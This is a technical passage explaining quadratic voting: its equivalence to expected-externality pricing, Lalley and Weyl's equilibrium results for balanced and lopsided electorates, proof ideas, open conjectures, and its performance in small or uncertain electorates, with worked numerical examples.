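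Quadratic voting replaces the coefficient f(0) with 1, so the organiser doesn't need to know it. This works because everyone's bids adjust together. Suppose a bid of b costs cb² and everyone bids k times her value. The total of the others' bids is then spread k times as widely as the total of their values, so the density of a tie falls to f(0)/k. A voter sets her marginal benefit, 2u f(0)/k, equal to her marginal cost, 2cb. Her bid equals ku, like everyone else's, when

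k = √(f(0)/c).

If the organiser sets c equal to f(0), then k is 1 and people bid their true values. If the organiser sets c equal to 1, as in quadratic voting, k is the square root of f(0), or about 0.14 in the example. A resident with a value of 3 would bid 3 under Goeree and Zhang's scheme and buy 0.42 votes under quadratic voting, paying 0.18 either way. Within the accuracy of the approximation, the two schemes differ only in the numbers people write on their ballots, and they lead to the same payments and the same choice.

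A wrong coefficient therefore changes the size of the bids but not which side wins. An organiser who believed the standard deviation was 4 when it was really 2 would set Goeree and Zhang's price at half the right level. Everyone would bid about 41% more than her value, which is no longer honest, but the bids would still be proportional to values and the right side would still win. The organiser needs to know the density only if she wants to read the bids as amounts of money.

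Under VCG, a resident can simply report what the light is worth to her, but under quadratic voting she also has to judge how likely a close result is. Eguia and colleagues assume this kind of knowledge in their own quadratic mechanism, where the voters know the distribution of values but the designer does not.

In a very small group the density is not flat, and bids can be far from proportional without causing any mistakes. Goeree and Zhang solve their scheme exactly for two voters. When values are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, Goeree and Zhang find that a voter with value u bids

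√(2(1 − e^(−u²/2)))

for her side. Someone with a value of 1 bids 0.89 and someone with a value of 3 bids only 1.41. The scheme still always selects the right option, because the person who cares more bids more. Once there are three or more voters, this is no longer enough. One person with a value of 3 should defeat two opponents with values of −1, but with these bids she would lose by 1.41 to 1.77.

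### Where the link fails

The approximation requires a tie to be near the middle of the likely results. Suppose the 101 residents' values still have a standard deviation of 2 but their average is +1. The others' total is then likely to be near 100, so a tie is five standard deviations away, and the density there is less than one ten-millionth. More importantly, the density now varies around that point. It is about twice as high at a total of +3 as at zero, and less than half as high at −3.

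An opponent who reports −3 changes the outcome when the others' total is between 0 and 3. A supporter who reports +3 changes it when that total is between −3 and 0. The total is more likely to fall in the first range, and the opponent's expected-externality charge is about 2.7 times the supporter's. Both charges are tiny, but no multiple of the square can match them, because −3 and +3 have the same square. Weyl describes the payments in lopsided electorates as "nothing like quadratic".

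Lalley and Weyl nevertheless call quadratic voting the large-population limit of Vickrey's scheme in their 2018 summary, without restricting the claim to balanced electorates. Weyl writes that the expected-externality mechanism partly inspired quadratic voting. He credits Vickrey with first seeing that such payments grow quadratically, and Tideman with drawing attention to this in 1983. But the connection to Vickrey's scheme can't explain why people would vote in proportion to their values when one side is the clear favourite. To explain that, Lalley and Weyl had to work out how the voters' own purchases affect the chance of a tie.

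## What happens in equilibrium when the two sides are evenly matched?

The number of votes people buy and the chance of a tie determine each other. If everyone buys fewer votes, the total stays closer to zero and ties become more likely, which gives each voter a reason to buy more. In equilibrium, the chance of a tie gives voters no reason to buy more or fewer votes than they already do.

Lalley and Weyl find that the equilibrium is quite different depending on whether the average value is zero. An average of exactly zero is a coincidence, since almost any change to the distribution would make it positive or negative. But they suggest that balanced electorates may be common in practice, because competition between candidates tends to push proposals towards the point where neither side has more at stake. The balanced case is also where the simple argument for proportional voting is closest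 to being right.

### The model

There are N voters, whose private values are independent draws from a distribution that everyone knows. Values lie between a negative minimum and a positive maximum, and the density of the distribution is smooth and above zero throughout that range. For instance, every value between −1 and 1 could be equally likely. The street light example doesn't meet these conditions, because its residents have only two possible values.

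A voter with value u who buys v votes receives

uΨ(V) − v²,

where V is the sum of everyone's votes and Ψ (psi) converts that sum into a result between −1, a complete defeat for the proposal, and 1, a complete victory. The formula omits the rebate because it doesn't affect anyone's choice.

Under the ordinary rule, Ψ would jump from −1 to 1 at zero. Lalley and Weyl replace the jump with a smooth rise over a narrow band, from −δ to δ. If δ is 0.1, a side that leads by a tenth of a vote or more wins outright, and a smaller lead gives a result in between. One interpretation is that the outcome of a very close vote is uncertain because of recounts and court challenges, as in the United States presidential election of 2000. Another is that a narrow victory may be only partial.

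The smoothing is there mainly for a technical reason. With a sharp jump, the benefit of a slightly larger purchase depends on how likely the other votes are to sum to one exact number. The equilibrium strategies are unknown at the start of the proof, and some strategies would make the total cluster at particular numbers or rarely land on others. The benefit might then change abruptly with the size of the purchase. Smoothing averages over a band of totals, so the benefit changes gradually whatever the other voters do. Lalley and Weyl conjecture that their results also hold for the sharp rule.

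There is always at least one equilibrium in which people with the same value buy the same number of votes and people with higher values buy more. This follows from a general theorem Philip Reny published in 2011. There may be several such equilibria, so Lalley and Weyl prove their results for all equilibria in which people with the same value act alike.

To judge these equilibria they use expected inefficiency, defined as

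EI = 1/2 − E[UΨ(V)] / (2E|U|),

where U is the sum of everyone's values. The group's total payoff is UΨ(V), since the payments return to the voters, and the most it could be is |U|. If the right side always wins outright, the two are equal and EI is 0. If the wrong side always wins outright, EI is 1, and deciding by coin toss gives 1/2. When values are equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, majority rule in a large electorate captures about 87% of the possible gain over a coin toss, so its expected inefficiency is about 6.7%.

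### Each voter's own pivotality

A voter still buys votes until their marginal cost, 2v, equals their marginal benefit. If S is the sum of the other voters' votes and ψ is the slope of Ψ, this means that

2v = uE[ψ(S + v)].

This has the same form as the rule v = pu, with pivotality equal to

p(v) = ½E[ψ(S + v)].

But pivotality now depends on the voter's own purchase. The slope ψ is zero unless the final total is within δ of a tie, so p(v) measures how likely the others' total is to be close to −v. That means a total near −0.3 for a supporter who buys 0.3 votes, near +0.3 for an opponent who buys 0.3 votes, and near zero for someone who buys almost nothing.

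Price-taking amounts to assuming that these totals are all equally likely. This is reasonable if each voter's purchase is small compared with the spread of the total, and whether it is depends on the equilibrium.

The equation can also have more than one solution. For a voter with an extreme value, both a small purchase and one large enough to reverse the expected result may satisfy it. Voters don't make these large purchases in a big balanced electorate, but the purchases matter when one side is the favourite.

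### How many votes people buy

Suppose that everyone buys p votes per unit of value. The others' total is then roughly normal with a standard deviation of pσ√(N − 1), where σ is the standard deviation of values. If the smoothing band is narrow compared with this spread, pivotality is the density of a tie, 1 / (pσ√(2π(N − 1))). In equilibrium it has to equal p. As in the comparison with the expected-externality charge, p is therefore the square root of the density of a tie in the others' values:

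p = 1 / (√σ (2π(N − 1))^(1/4)).

When every value between −1 and 1 is equally likely, σ is 1/√3, or about 0.58. The table gives the formula's results for electorates of three sizes.

| Voters | Votes bought by a voter with value 1 | Standard deviation of the others' total | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.26 | 1.5 | 0.023 |
| 10,001 | 0.083 | 4.8 | 0.0023 |
| 1,000,001 | 0.026 | 15 | 0.00023 |

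Purchases shrink in proportion to N^(−1/4), so an electorate 100 times as large reduces each one by a factor of about 3.2. This is the rate at which purchases and pivotality fall in proportion to each other. If purchases didn't shrink, the spread of the total would grow like √N, and a tie would soon be too unlikely to justify them. If they shrank like 1/√N, the spread and pivotality would stay the same, so everyone would have a reason to buy much more.

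The spread of the total meanwhile grows like N^(1/4), so a single purchase becomes very small in comparison. With 101 voters, a person with a value of 1 buys 0.26 votes, and the others' total is about 1.5% less likely to be near −0.26 than near zero. Her pivotality and her votes per unit of value are therefore both about 1.5% lower than those of someone who buys almost nothing. With 10,001 voters, the difference is about 0.015%. Treating pivotality as fixed is a good approximation here even with about a hundred voters.

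The constant in the formula differs between versions of Lalley and Weyl's paper. The February 2015 version has a rate √2 times as high, at which a person with a value of 1 would buy 0.37 votes in an electorate of 101. But if everyone bought at that rate, the density of a tie would be only about 0.19, so each voter would gain by buying fewer votes.

### The theorem

The calculation began by supposing that everyone buys in proportion to value. Lalley and Weyl's theorem removes that assumption. For a balanced electorate, they prove that every equilibrium satisfies

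|v(u)/u − p| ≤ ε_N p,

where v(u) is the number of votes that a person with value u buys and ε_N is a number, the same for every voter, that shrinks to zero as the electorate grows. They also prove that the average vote total becomes negligible compared with its spread, and that expected inefficiency goes to zero.

The result about the average total is needed because small errors add up if they all favour the same side. Take 10,001 voters whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. The supporters' values sum to about 2,500 and the opponents' to about −2,500, and the sizes of these sums typically differ by around 58. If supporters bought 2% more votes per unit of value than opponents did, the effect on the result would be the same as adding 50 to the supporters' total value. Expected inefficiency would then be about 16%, more than twice that of majority rule.

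If there is no such lean, small errors do little harm, because the vote total is still close to p times the total value. The two can have different signs only when the total value is near zero, and then the worse option is almost as good as the better one. If the vote total is off by a tenth of its standard deviation, for example, expected inefficiency is only about 0.25%.

### How the proof works

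The best strategies depend on how the vote total is distributed, which in turn depends on the strategies voters use. Lalley and Weyl can't assume either at the start, so they narrow down the possible equilibria in stages.

In equilibrium, people with higher values buy more votes. If extra votes are worth their price to one supporter, they must be worth it to another who cares more, because both face the same chances and the same prices. Everyone with a value other than zero also buys at least a fraction of a vote. Otherwise everyone in some range of values near zero would buy nothing, and there would be some chance that the entire electorate fell within that range and the vote tied at exactly zero. A voter could then gain by buying a tiny amount ε, because the expected benefit would be proportional to ε and the cost would be only ε².

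The next step is to show that voters roughly agree about pivotality. Take two groups of voters with different ranges of values, neither too close to zero nor too close to the extremes. A voter knows from her own value which group she belongs to, but she is only one person among thousands, so this hardly changes the odds that the electorate contains, say, 2,000 people from one group and 1,900 from the other. The mix of values determines how likely a close result is, so both groups face nearly the same pivotality.

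This doesn't rule out unusual behaviour at the extremes, which Lalley and Weyl limit using anti-concentration bounds. These bounds limit the chance that a sum of many independent quantities, such as the vote total, lands in a narrow interval. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, for instance, the chance of exactly 5,000 heads is under 1%. If ordinary voters bought many votes, the total would be widely spread and a close result would be unlikely, but then they would have no reason to buy so many.

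The bounds imply that if anyone buys more than some fixed number of votes, ordinary voters buy at most an amount proportional to 1/√N. They also imply that only people whose values lie within a distance proportional to N^(−3/2) of the minimum or maximum can make such large purchases. With 10,000 voters, that distance is a constant times one millionth.

Lalley and Weyl differentiate the equation for a voter's best purchase to find how purchases change as values rise. The resulting formula for the slope of v(u) stays well behaved as long as purchases are small. The number of votes can jump at some value only if voters on one side of the jump buy a substantial number, so any jump must occur in the tiny ranges near the extremes of value. Everywhere else, purchases vary smoothly and are proportional to value up to a small percentage error.

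In a balanced electorate, where the average value is zero, the number of votes people buy doesn't jump, even at extreme values. Someone will buy a large number of votes only if the others' total has a good chance of being close enough for those votes to change the result. But in a balanced electorate the possible totals are spread out enough that this would also mean a good chance of a near tie, and ordinary voters would respond by buying more votes than the anti-concentration bounds allow. The argument fails in a lopsided electorate, where a few people with extreme values may buy enough votes to overturn the result.

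### Why the total doesn't lean to one side

The last stage of the proof has to rule out the kind of lean that could make quadratic voting worse than majority rule. Averaging the equation for the best purchase over all possible values and adding up the N voters gives

E[V] = ½E[Uψ(V)].

The left side is the average vote total. The right side is approximately p times the average total value in near ties, because ψ(V) is zero whenever the result isn't close.

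Suppose the supporters led by an average of m votes. A near tie would then require the opponents to have more at stake than the supporters, by about m/p. The right side of the equation would be about p × (−m/p), or −m, while the left side would be m. The two sides can be equal only if m is about zero.

The voters' incentives show the same correction. If the supporters are slightly ahead on average, the other voters' total is more likely to be a little above zero than a little below it. An opponent's votes change the outcome when that total is slightly in favour, so they are more likely to be decisive than a supporter's. Opponents therefore buy more votes per unit of value, which tends to reduce the supporters' lead.

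The normal curve is not accurate enough to make this argument rigorous, because the error in the central limit theorem can be larger than the slight differences in pivotality between supporters and opponents. Lalley and Weyl therefore use an Edgeworth expansion, which corrects the normal curve for skewness and other features of the distribution and puts tighter limits on the remaining error. They show that the average total cannot stay above any fixed fraction of its standard deviation as the electorate grows, because a positive number would then have to equal a negative one.

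Ruling this out shows that the density of the vote total is nearly constant across the smoothing band and has the value given by the simple calculation, which confirms the formula for p.

### How quickly the inefficiency disappears

The theorem for balanced electorates doesn't give the rate at which inefficiency goes to zero. Part of the loss comes from the smoothing, because a side that wins by less than δ gets only part of the benefit. The vote total falls within δ of zero with probability of about 2δp, and the total value at stake is then at most about δ/p. Multiplying these gives 2δ², which doesn't depend on N. The typical total value grows like √N, so this loss shrinks like 1/√N as a share of that value. With δ equal to 0.1 and 101 voters whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, the share is at most about 0.2%.

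For the sharp rule there is no such loss. Lalley and Weyl cite a heuristic calculation by Weyl that puts expected inefficiency in a large balanced electorate at approximately

μ₃² / (16σ⁶N),

where μ₃ is the average of the cubed values. It is positive when a small number of intense supporters face many mild opponents, and negative when the intense minority is on the other side. Nobody has proved the formula, but a short calculation reproduces it.

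Buying more votes lowers a voter's pivotality slightly, because the others' total is less likely to be far from zero. For a voter with value u, the reduction is about u²/(2Nσ²) as a share of p. Her votes therefore understate her value by about u³/(2Nσ²). The cube makes this shortfall much larger for people who care intensely. Added up over all N voters, the shortfalls on the two sides don't cancel if the distribution is skewed, and the vote behaves as though the total value were lower by

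b = μ₃ / (2σ²).

The group makes a mistake only when the true total lies between 0 and b. Both the chance of this and the average loss when it happens are proportional to b. If the total is roughly normal with variance Nσ², the expected inefficiency is b²/(4Nσ²), and substituting for b gives Weyl's formula.

Suppose that a quarter of voters have values spread evenly between 0 and 3 and the rest have values spread evenly between −1 and 0. The average value is zero, σ is 1 and μ₃ is 1.5. The theorem doesn't allow the density's jump at zero, but smoothing it would barely change these figures. The intense supporters' shortfall has the same effect as lowering the total value by 0.75, while the total among 101 voters is typically about 10 above or below zero. The formula gives an expected inefficiency of about 0.14%. Majority rule would almost always reject the proposal. In this electorate, that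 is no better than tossing a coin, so majority rule's expected inefficiency is about 50%.

The formula probably overstates the loss from quadratic voting. It matches a calculation that includes the shortfall in intense voters' purchases but leaves out how supporters and opponents adjust when the total leans to one side. Weyl describes his calculations of this kind as conservative upper bounds. If the distribution is symmetric, μ₃ is zero and the formula gives a loss of zero, which suggests that the loss under the sharp rule then shrinks faster than 1/N.

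## What happens in equilibrium when one side is favoured?

In most electorates the average value isn't zero, so with enough voters it is almost certain which side has more at stake. Suppose there are 1,000 voters whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 2. The expected total is 500, with a standard deviation of about 27. A total below zero would be 18 standard deviations below that, which practically never happens. Everybody knows that the proposal ought to pass, so voters seem to have little reason to pay to vote on it.

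In a balanced electorate, a tie becomes more likely when everyone buys fewer votes, which gives people a reason to buy more. This correction hardly works when one side is favoured. If everyone buys 0.1 votes per unit of value, the vote total is about 50 with a standard deviation of 2.7. If everyone cuts back to 0.01, both numbers fall by a factor of ten, so a tie is still 18 standard deviations away. Under a sharp majority rule, the chance of changing the outcome would justify people's purchases only once they had fallen to about 10⁻³⁷ votes per unit of value.

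But this can't be an equilibrium either. The proposal would win by less than 10⁻³⁴ votes, so any one of the roughly 333 opponents could defeat it for almost no money. Many would try, which would make the result uncertain and give the supporters a reason to buy votes after all.

Lalley and Weyl showed in *Nash Equilibria for a Quadratic Voting Game* (2014) that the equilibrium lies between these two situations. There is a very small chance that the electorate contains an opponent who buys enough votes to overturn the result. That chance gives everyone else a reason to buy votes, and their votes make overturning the result too expensive for nearly every opponent.

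### Moderates and extremists

The theorems use the same model as the balanced case, including the smoothing band from −δ to δ. We assume that the average value, μ, is positive. L is the size of the lowest value, which is 1 in the example. If μ is negative, the same results hold with the two sides exchanged.

Lalley and Weyl prove that expected inefficiency goes to zero as the electorate grows. They also describe how people vote. In any equilibrium where people with the same value act alike, nearly everyone in a large electorate buys about

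v(u) = αu / (μN)

votes, where α is a fixed number that doesn't depend on N. Adding these up over N voters gives a total of about α, since the values sum to about μN. The total is close to α with a probability that approaches 1.

The exceptions are opponents whose values lie within a distance proportional to 1/N² of the minimum. The number of votes jumps at that cutoff. Anyone closer to the minimum buys about α − w votes against the proposal, bringing the final total down from α to some number w inside the smoothing band. The chance that a particular voter has such a value is of order 1/N², so with N voters the chance that at least one does is of order 1/N, and the chance that two or more do is of order 1/N².

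Lalley and Weyl call the first kind of voter a moderate and the second kind an extremist. The names describe how people vote more than what they want. In the example, a supporter with a value of 2 is a moderate, although she cares twice as much about the outcome as any extremist. Nearly all the strong opponents are moderates too. Extremists appear only on the side that expects to lose.

### What it costs to overturn the result

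To find α, consider an opponent with a value of −L. If she buys almost nothing, the proposal passes and she loses L. If she buys α − w votes, the outcome is Ψ(w), on the scale from −1 (defeat) to 1 (victory), and her payoff is −LΨ(w) − (α − w)². She is indifferent between the two when

(α − w)² = (1 − Ψ(w))L.

The left side is the price of her votes and the right side is what the change of outcome is worth to her. She also has to choose the best w. One more vote costs her 2(α − w) at the margin and gains her Lψ(w), where ψ is the slope of Ψ, so

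2(α − w) = Lψ(w).

These two equations determine α and w. Lalley and Weyl prove that the equations have exactly one relevant solution if the smoothing band is narrow enough (in their units, if δ is less than 1/√2, about 0.71). A very gradual outcome rule can remove extremists, and the total then settles at δ, the edge of the band.

As the band narrows, w approaches zero and the extremist's purchase reverses the outcome almost completely. The first equation becomes α² = 2L, so

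α = √(2L).

This is also the most votes that anyone with a value of −L would buy. (One passage of Lalley and Weyl's 2018 text leaves out the 2.) So in equilibrium, the winning side's lead is just large enough that the most determined opponent is willing to pay to reverse it, but almost nobody else is.

If the lead were smaller, a fixed fraction of the electorate would gain by buying enough votes to overturn it. With a lead of 1.3 in the example, reversing the result would cost 1.69, and everyone with a value below −0.845 would gain by doing so. An electorate of 1,000 would include about 52 such people on average. Close results would then be common, so moderates would buy more votes and the lead would grow.

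If the lead were larger than √(2L), no opponent would find it worth overturning. Everyone would then buy votes in proportion to their values, so the result could be close only if the sample of values were extremely unusual, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially as N grows. Moderates would therefore have almost no reason to buy votes, and the lead would collapse.

The proof follows the same two steps, and the second needs a lower limit on how many votes people buy. Lalley and Weyl show that in any equilibrium, somebody with a value close to the maximum or minimum must buy at least a constant divided by N votes. Otherwise, there would be a substantial chance of a total so small that a voter could gain by buying a few times as many votes as everyone else combined. This lower limit means that purchases can't shrink exponentially as N grows, which rules out a lead larger than α.

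### How often an extremist appears

The chance of an extremist follows from setting the moderates' condition beside the extremist's. A moderate with value u buys votes until 2v = uE[ψ(S)], where S is the total of the other voters. We know that v is αu/(μN), so

E[ψ(S)] = 2α / (μN).

The slope ψ is zero unless the total is inside the smoothing band, and without an extremist it almost never is. If q is the probability that there is one extremist among the other voters, the left side is therefore about qψ(w). The extremist's own condition says that ψ(w) equals 2(α − w)/L. Substituting this and solving for q gives

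q = αL / ((α − w)μN),

which is approximately L/(μN) when the band is narrow.

With values between −1 and 2 and a sharp rule, α is √2, about 1.41, and μN is 500. A voter with a value of 1 buys 1.41/500, or about 0.0028 votes. The chance that the electorate contains an extremist is 1/500. A voter has a one-third chance of having a value below zero, spread evenly between −1 and 0, so the cutoff for extremists must be within 0.000006 of −1. An opponent with a value of −0.9999 buys about 0.0028 votes, while one with a value of −0.999999 buys about 1.41.

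| Voters | Votes bought by a voter with value 1 | Chance of an extremist | Total paid by all moderates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0028 | 1 in 500 | 0.008 |
| 10,000 | 0.00028 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.0008 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000028 | 1 in 500,000 | 0.000008 |

When one side is favoured, the number of votes each person buys falls like 1/N, where N is the number of voters. This is much faster than the N^(−1/4) rate in a balanced electorate. The price of overturning the result stays at 2, however many people vote.

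When an extremist appears, the wrong side wins and the group loses almost everything it could have gained. The expected inefficiency is therefore also about L/(μN), or 0.2% with 1,000 voters. In Lalley and Weyl's 2015 version, the constant L/μ comes from a heuristic calculation by Weyl. For an electorate modelled on California's 2008 referendum on gay marriage, it is a little over 9, which would mean an inefficiency of about 0.1% with 10,000 voters.

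In money, the expected loss does not shrink as the electorate grows. A defeat changes the group's total payoff from about +500 to about −500 and happens with probability of about 1/500, so the expected loss is about 2. In general it is 2L. It vanishes only as a share of the total value, which grows with the electorate. The extremist hardly benefits, because she pays about 2 for a change worth about 2 to her.

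These figures are limits for large N. With 1,000 voters, the moderates' total still varies by about 5% of its average, so an extremist can't be sure how many votes she needs. When the two conditions include this variation, the average lead is about 1.26, and an extremist buys 1.38 votes and wins about 95% of the time. The expected inefficiency falls slightly, to about 0.17%.

The weaker an electorate's lean, the more voters it needs before the limit is a good approximation. If values were spread evenly between −1 and 1.1, the total value of 1,000 voters would average 50 with a standard deviation of 19. Ordinary variation in who the voters are could then produce a near tie, even without an extremist.

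### Efficiency without a shared pivotality

The simple argument for quadratic voting relies on the assumption that everyone faces the same pivotality, which is false in a lopsided electorate. A voter's votes per unit of value equal their pivotality. In the example, this ratio is about 0.0028 for a moderate and about 1.41 for an extremist, which is 500 times as high.

The difference arises because the total is so predictable. A moderate opponent's first few thousandths of a vote affect the result only if somebody else has already brought the total close to a tie. But a person who has bought 1.40 votes against the proposal has brought the total close to a tie herself, so her next few hundredths of a vote will probably decide the outcome. Additional votes become more valuable as she approaches the others' total, so the best purchase is either very small or large enough to win. Price-taking assumes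 that the value of an additional vote doesn't depend on how many she has bought.

The group still nearly always gets the efficient result. Moderates on both sides face almost the same pivotality, so their votes add up to a small multiple of their total value. The people who face a different pivotality, and so don't vote in proportion to their values, are absent 499 times out of 500. In the balanced case, the result is efficient because everyone votes in proportion to value.

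Majority rule would do even better in this electorate. On average, two thirds of the voters support the proposal, and among 1,000 of them a majority against it would be about 11 standard deviations from the expected result. Quadratic voting adds a small risk of the wrong result, while majority rule has practically none. That risk is worth taking when the favoured side is a minority. Suppose a quarter of voters have values spread between 0 and 4 and the rest have values between −1 and 0, so the average is 0.125. With 10,000 voters, majority rule almost always rejects the proposal, although its supporters almost always have the larger total value. Under quadratic voting, the same formula gives an inefficiency of about 0.08%.

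### When there is no lowest value

All this depends on values having a minimum, so that there is a price no opponent would pay. If values can be arbitrarily negative, the most extreme opponent tends to be more extreme in a larger electorate, and the lead has to grow to deter them. Lalley and Weyl report a heuristic extension by Weyl to fat-tailed distributions, in which the chance of a value below −x falls like x^(−a). Inefficiency then shrinks like N^(−(a−1)/(a+1)). For a = 3, which they consider a reasonable approximation to the US income distribution, it shrinks only like 1/√N.

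The reasoning about moderates and extremists lets us roughly estimate the losses. Suppose that the average value is 0.5, that a third of voters are opponents, and that the chance of a voter's value being below −x is x^(−3)/3 for any x above 1. With 10,000 voters, the cutoff for acting as an extremist is about −59, and the chance that at least one voter's value is below it is about 1.6%. With a million voters, the cutoff is about −590 and the chance is about 0.16%. These losses are still small, but with 10,000 voters the risk is about 80 times as high as in the earlier example, where no value was below −1. A few people with a lot at stake, or a lot of money, therefore matter much more to quadratic voting when their side is likely to lose.

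### Is this equilibrium believable?

In the example with a million voters, the moderates pay a total of 0.000008 to decide a question on which changing the outcome is worth a million. They pay anything only because there is a 1 in 500,000 chance that an extremist is among the voters. Game theory assumes that people will act on such a small probability, which seems doubtful.

Even with 1,000 voters, moderates have little incentive to vote. A moderate who buys the best number of votes, v = pu, gains an expected 2puv − v² = v². For someone with a value of 1, this is 0.000008. If a unit of value is worth $1,000, she gains less than one cent by voting, so even a slight inconvenience would outweigh it. If moderates stay away, the lead that deters opponents disappears.

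The equilibrium also requires opponents to judge the lead very precisely. If they all believed it was 1% smaller than it is, anyone with a value below about −0.98 would think it worth overturning. An electorate of 1,000 would contain six or seven such people on average, and together they would easily defeat the proposal. Two opponents who colluded to share the cost would also defeat it.

Kaplow and Kominers (2017) doubt that real voters would behave this way, because of the "complex and refined nature of equilibrium play". They think it more plausible that social and psychological forces would mostly determine how people vote, and that theorists would need a different research programme to study the consequences. They apply some of the same reasoning to ordinary elections, where the chance of deciding the result is also far too small to explain why many people vote.

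But the same forces might make extremists less of a problem. Weyl considers voters who overestimate their chance of being pivotal and voters who want to express a preference whatever the result, both of whom buy more votes than they would in equilibrium. If everyone in the example bought 0.01 votes per unit of value, the proposal would lead by 5 votes. Overturning it would cost 25, and no opponent would pay more than 2. The result would then be right even though hardly anyone behaved as the theory predicts.

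This result doesn't need the theorem's finer details, but it does depend on the assumption that people on both sides overbuy by roughly the same factor. In a strongly lopsided electorate, that assumption can be quite inaccurate without changing which side wins. In the example, the supporters' total value is about 667 and the opponents' about 167, so opponents would have to buy about four times as many votes per unit of value as supporters do before they won. The prediction that the favoured side usually wins is therefore more believable than the equilibrium that Lalley and Weyl use to derive it. They concede that participants in experiments don't play exactly as the theory predicts.

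### What remains unproved

The theorems assume a smoothed outcome, while nearly every real vote has a sharp threshold. The figures above for a sharp rule come from letting the electorate grow large and then shrinking the band. Lalley and Weyl have only their conjecture for the sharp rule, and a proof would have to shrink the band before letting the electorate grow.

They also consider only symmetric equilibria, in which people with the same value act alike. This excludes, for example, an equilibrium where everyone expects one particular resident to buy a large number of votes and leaves it to her. Lalley and Weyl conjecture that such arrangements make little difference in a large group because each person is such a small part of it. They also conjecture that the equilibrium is unique, except that a voter exactly at the cutoff can choose either purchase. There might still be equilibria that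 differ in more important ways, but the efficiency result covers every symmetric equilibrium, so it doesn't depend on uniqueness.

The assumption that voters' values are independent matters more. When values are correlated, opponents of a popular proposal will expect a closer result than its supporters do. Weyl points out that the side expected to lose then buys more votes per unit of value, and that some inefficiency can remain however large the electorate is. He explores examples but doesn't prove a general theorem, and according to the abstract of the published version, the analysis relies on "structural conjectures" because full proofs are so difficult.

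The claimed speed of convergence has changed from paper to paper. The abstract of the 2014 draft says that the inefficiency of any equilibrium "decays like 1/n". The February 2015 version claims to prove this only for lopsided electorates and conjectures it for balanced ones. The theorems in the 2018 version of the proofs state that inefficiency goes to zero but give no rate. Yet Lalley and Weyl's summary article of the same year cites the proofs for a rate that is "generically" 1/N.

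For lopsided electorates the gap is small. The 2018 theorem shows that extremists' values lie within a distance proportional to 1/N² of the minimum value, so the chance that the electorate includes one is proportional to 1/N. Without an extremist, the chance of a close result is exponentially small, so the rate can be derived in a few lines. Nobody appears to have published a proof that extends the result to the sharp rule or to correlated values.

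## How well does the result hold in small groups and with imperfect voters?

The theorems apply to very large electorates whose members know the distribution of values and calculate perfectly. For other groups, most of the evidence comes from Weyl's examples and approximate calculations, which are not proofs. Weyl calls a result a "claim" when he is at least 90% confident in it and a "conjecture" when he is about 75% confident.

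### Small groups

Lalley and Weyl apply the formula for balanced electorates to an electorate modelled on California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage. A small minority has a great deal at stake, and enough other voters mildly oppose same-sex marriage to make the average value zero. Under quadratic voting, expected inefficiency is about 4.5% in a community of 101 voters and about 0.0045% in a city of 100,001, all of it from rejecting same-sex marriage too often. Majority rule would reject it almost every time, with an inefficiency of about 50%.

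More precise calculations suggest that the formula overstates the loss by a factor of two or three in groups of moderate size. It is useless in very small groups because it is proportional to 1/(N − 1). For ten voters in the referendum example, it gives a loss of 50%, the same as deciding by coin toss. Lalley and Weyl say that their bounds are almost uninformative for fewer than about 50 voters.

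In a small group, one person's purchase is no longer small compared with the spread of the others' total. The approximation for balanced electorates implies that a voter whose value is three standard deviations from zero buys about 4.5% too few votes for her value when there are 100 voters, and 45% too few when there are ten. The approximation fails when the shortfall is that large.

Weyl computed equilibria numerically for groups of this size in a companion paper, *The Efficiency of Quadratic Voting in Finite Populations*, which Bharat Chandar later joined as co-author. Lalley and Weyl report that inefficiency never exceeded 4% in these examples and was much lower in most, while majority rule often did badly. This is encouraging for committees, but the examples don't prove that inefficiency always stays below 4%.

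In the examples, members also know only the distribution of one another's values, but people on a small committee often know exactly who wants what. Suppose that three neighbours know each other's values and disagree about a gate. If they don't randomise, no set of purchases is an equilibrium under the sharp rule. The losing side would save its money by buying nothing, so the winning side would need only a tiny fraction of a vote, and then the losers could reverse the result for almost nothing.

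*Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) proves bounds on how far an equilibrium can fall short of the best outcome under the quadratic mechanism of Eguia and colleagues. The bounds hold for any set of participants, including small groups, and don't assume that participants' values come from a particular distribution. They cover equilibria in which nobody randomises.

Even a large group can behave like a small one if a few members have far more at stake than everyone else. Lalley and Weyl report losses of several percent in populations of many thousands when one side is favoured and extreme values are as common as very high incomes are in the United States. These losses become negligible once the population reaches millions.

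### Uncertainty about the electorate

Weyl also examines what happens when voters are unsure about the distribution of values. Suppose a large town votes on street lights, which supporters value at +3 and opponents at −1. Nobody knows what share of residents are supporters, and before considering their own opinions, residents think any share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The lights are worth having if the share is above 25%.

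Each resident's own opinion then acts as a poll of one person. By Bayes's rule, a supporter gives shares near γ a probability proportional to γ, and an opponent gives them a probability proportional to 1 − γ.

In a large electorate, a tie can happen only if the share of supporters is very close to one particular number, γ\*. If γ\* were 25%, opponents would think a tie three times as likely as supporters would (0.75 against 0.25), so they would buy three times as many votes per unit of value. At a share of 25% the opponents would then win easily, so this can't be where the vote ties. To find the share at which it does, multiply each side's numbers, value and estimate of pivotality:

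γ\* × 3 × γ\* = (1 − γ\*) × 1 × (1 − γ\*).

The solution is about 36.6%. Whenever between 25% and 36.6% of residents want the lights, quadratic voting wrongly rejects them.

Weyl calls this extra buying by the expected losers the Bayesian underdog effect, a term from David Myatt's work on ordinary elections. In the town, the expected inefficiency of quadratic voting is about 2.2%. Under majority rule, the town doesn't install the lights until half the residents want them, and the inefficiency is 10%.

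This bias moves the point at which the vote ties only part of the way towards the share of support people expected. In examples of this kind, Weyl's formula implies that the odds of support at which the vote ties are the geometric mean of the odds at which it should tie (1 to 3 in the town) and the odds people expected beforehand (1 to 1). If the tie point moved all the way to the expected share, supporters and opponents would agree about how likely a tie was, and the bias that moved it would disappear.

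In the referendum example, Weyl assumes that 4% of voters oppose a ban on same-sex marriage and would pay $34,000 on average to defeat it. The other 96% are split over the ban and would pay $5,000 on average to get their way. Support across the whole electorate is uncertain, with a mean of 52% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The ban should pass only if about 62% of the electorate favours it, but it passes at about 57% under quadratic voting and at 50% under majority rule. Expected inefficiency is 4% for quadratic voting and 47% for majority rule. If the standard deviation is 20 points, these fall to 1.2% and 7%.

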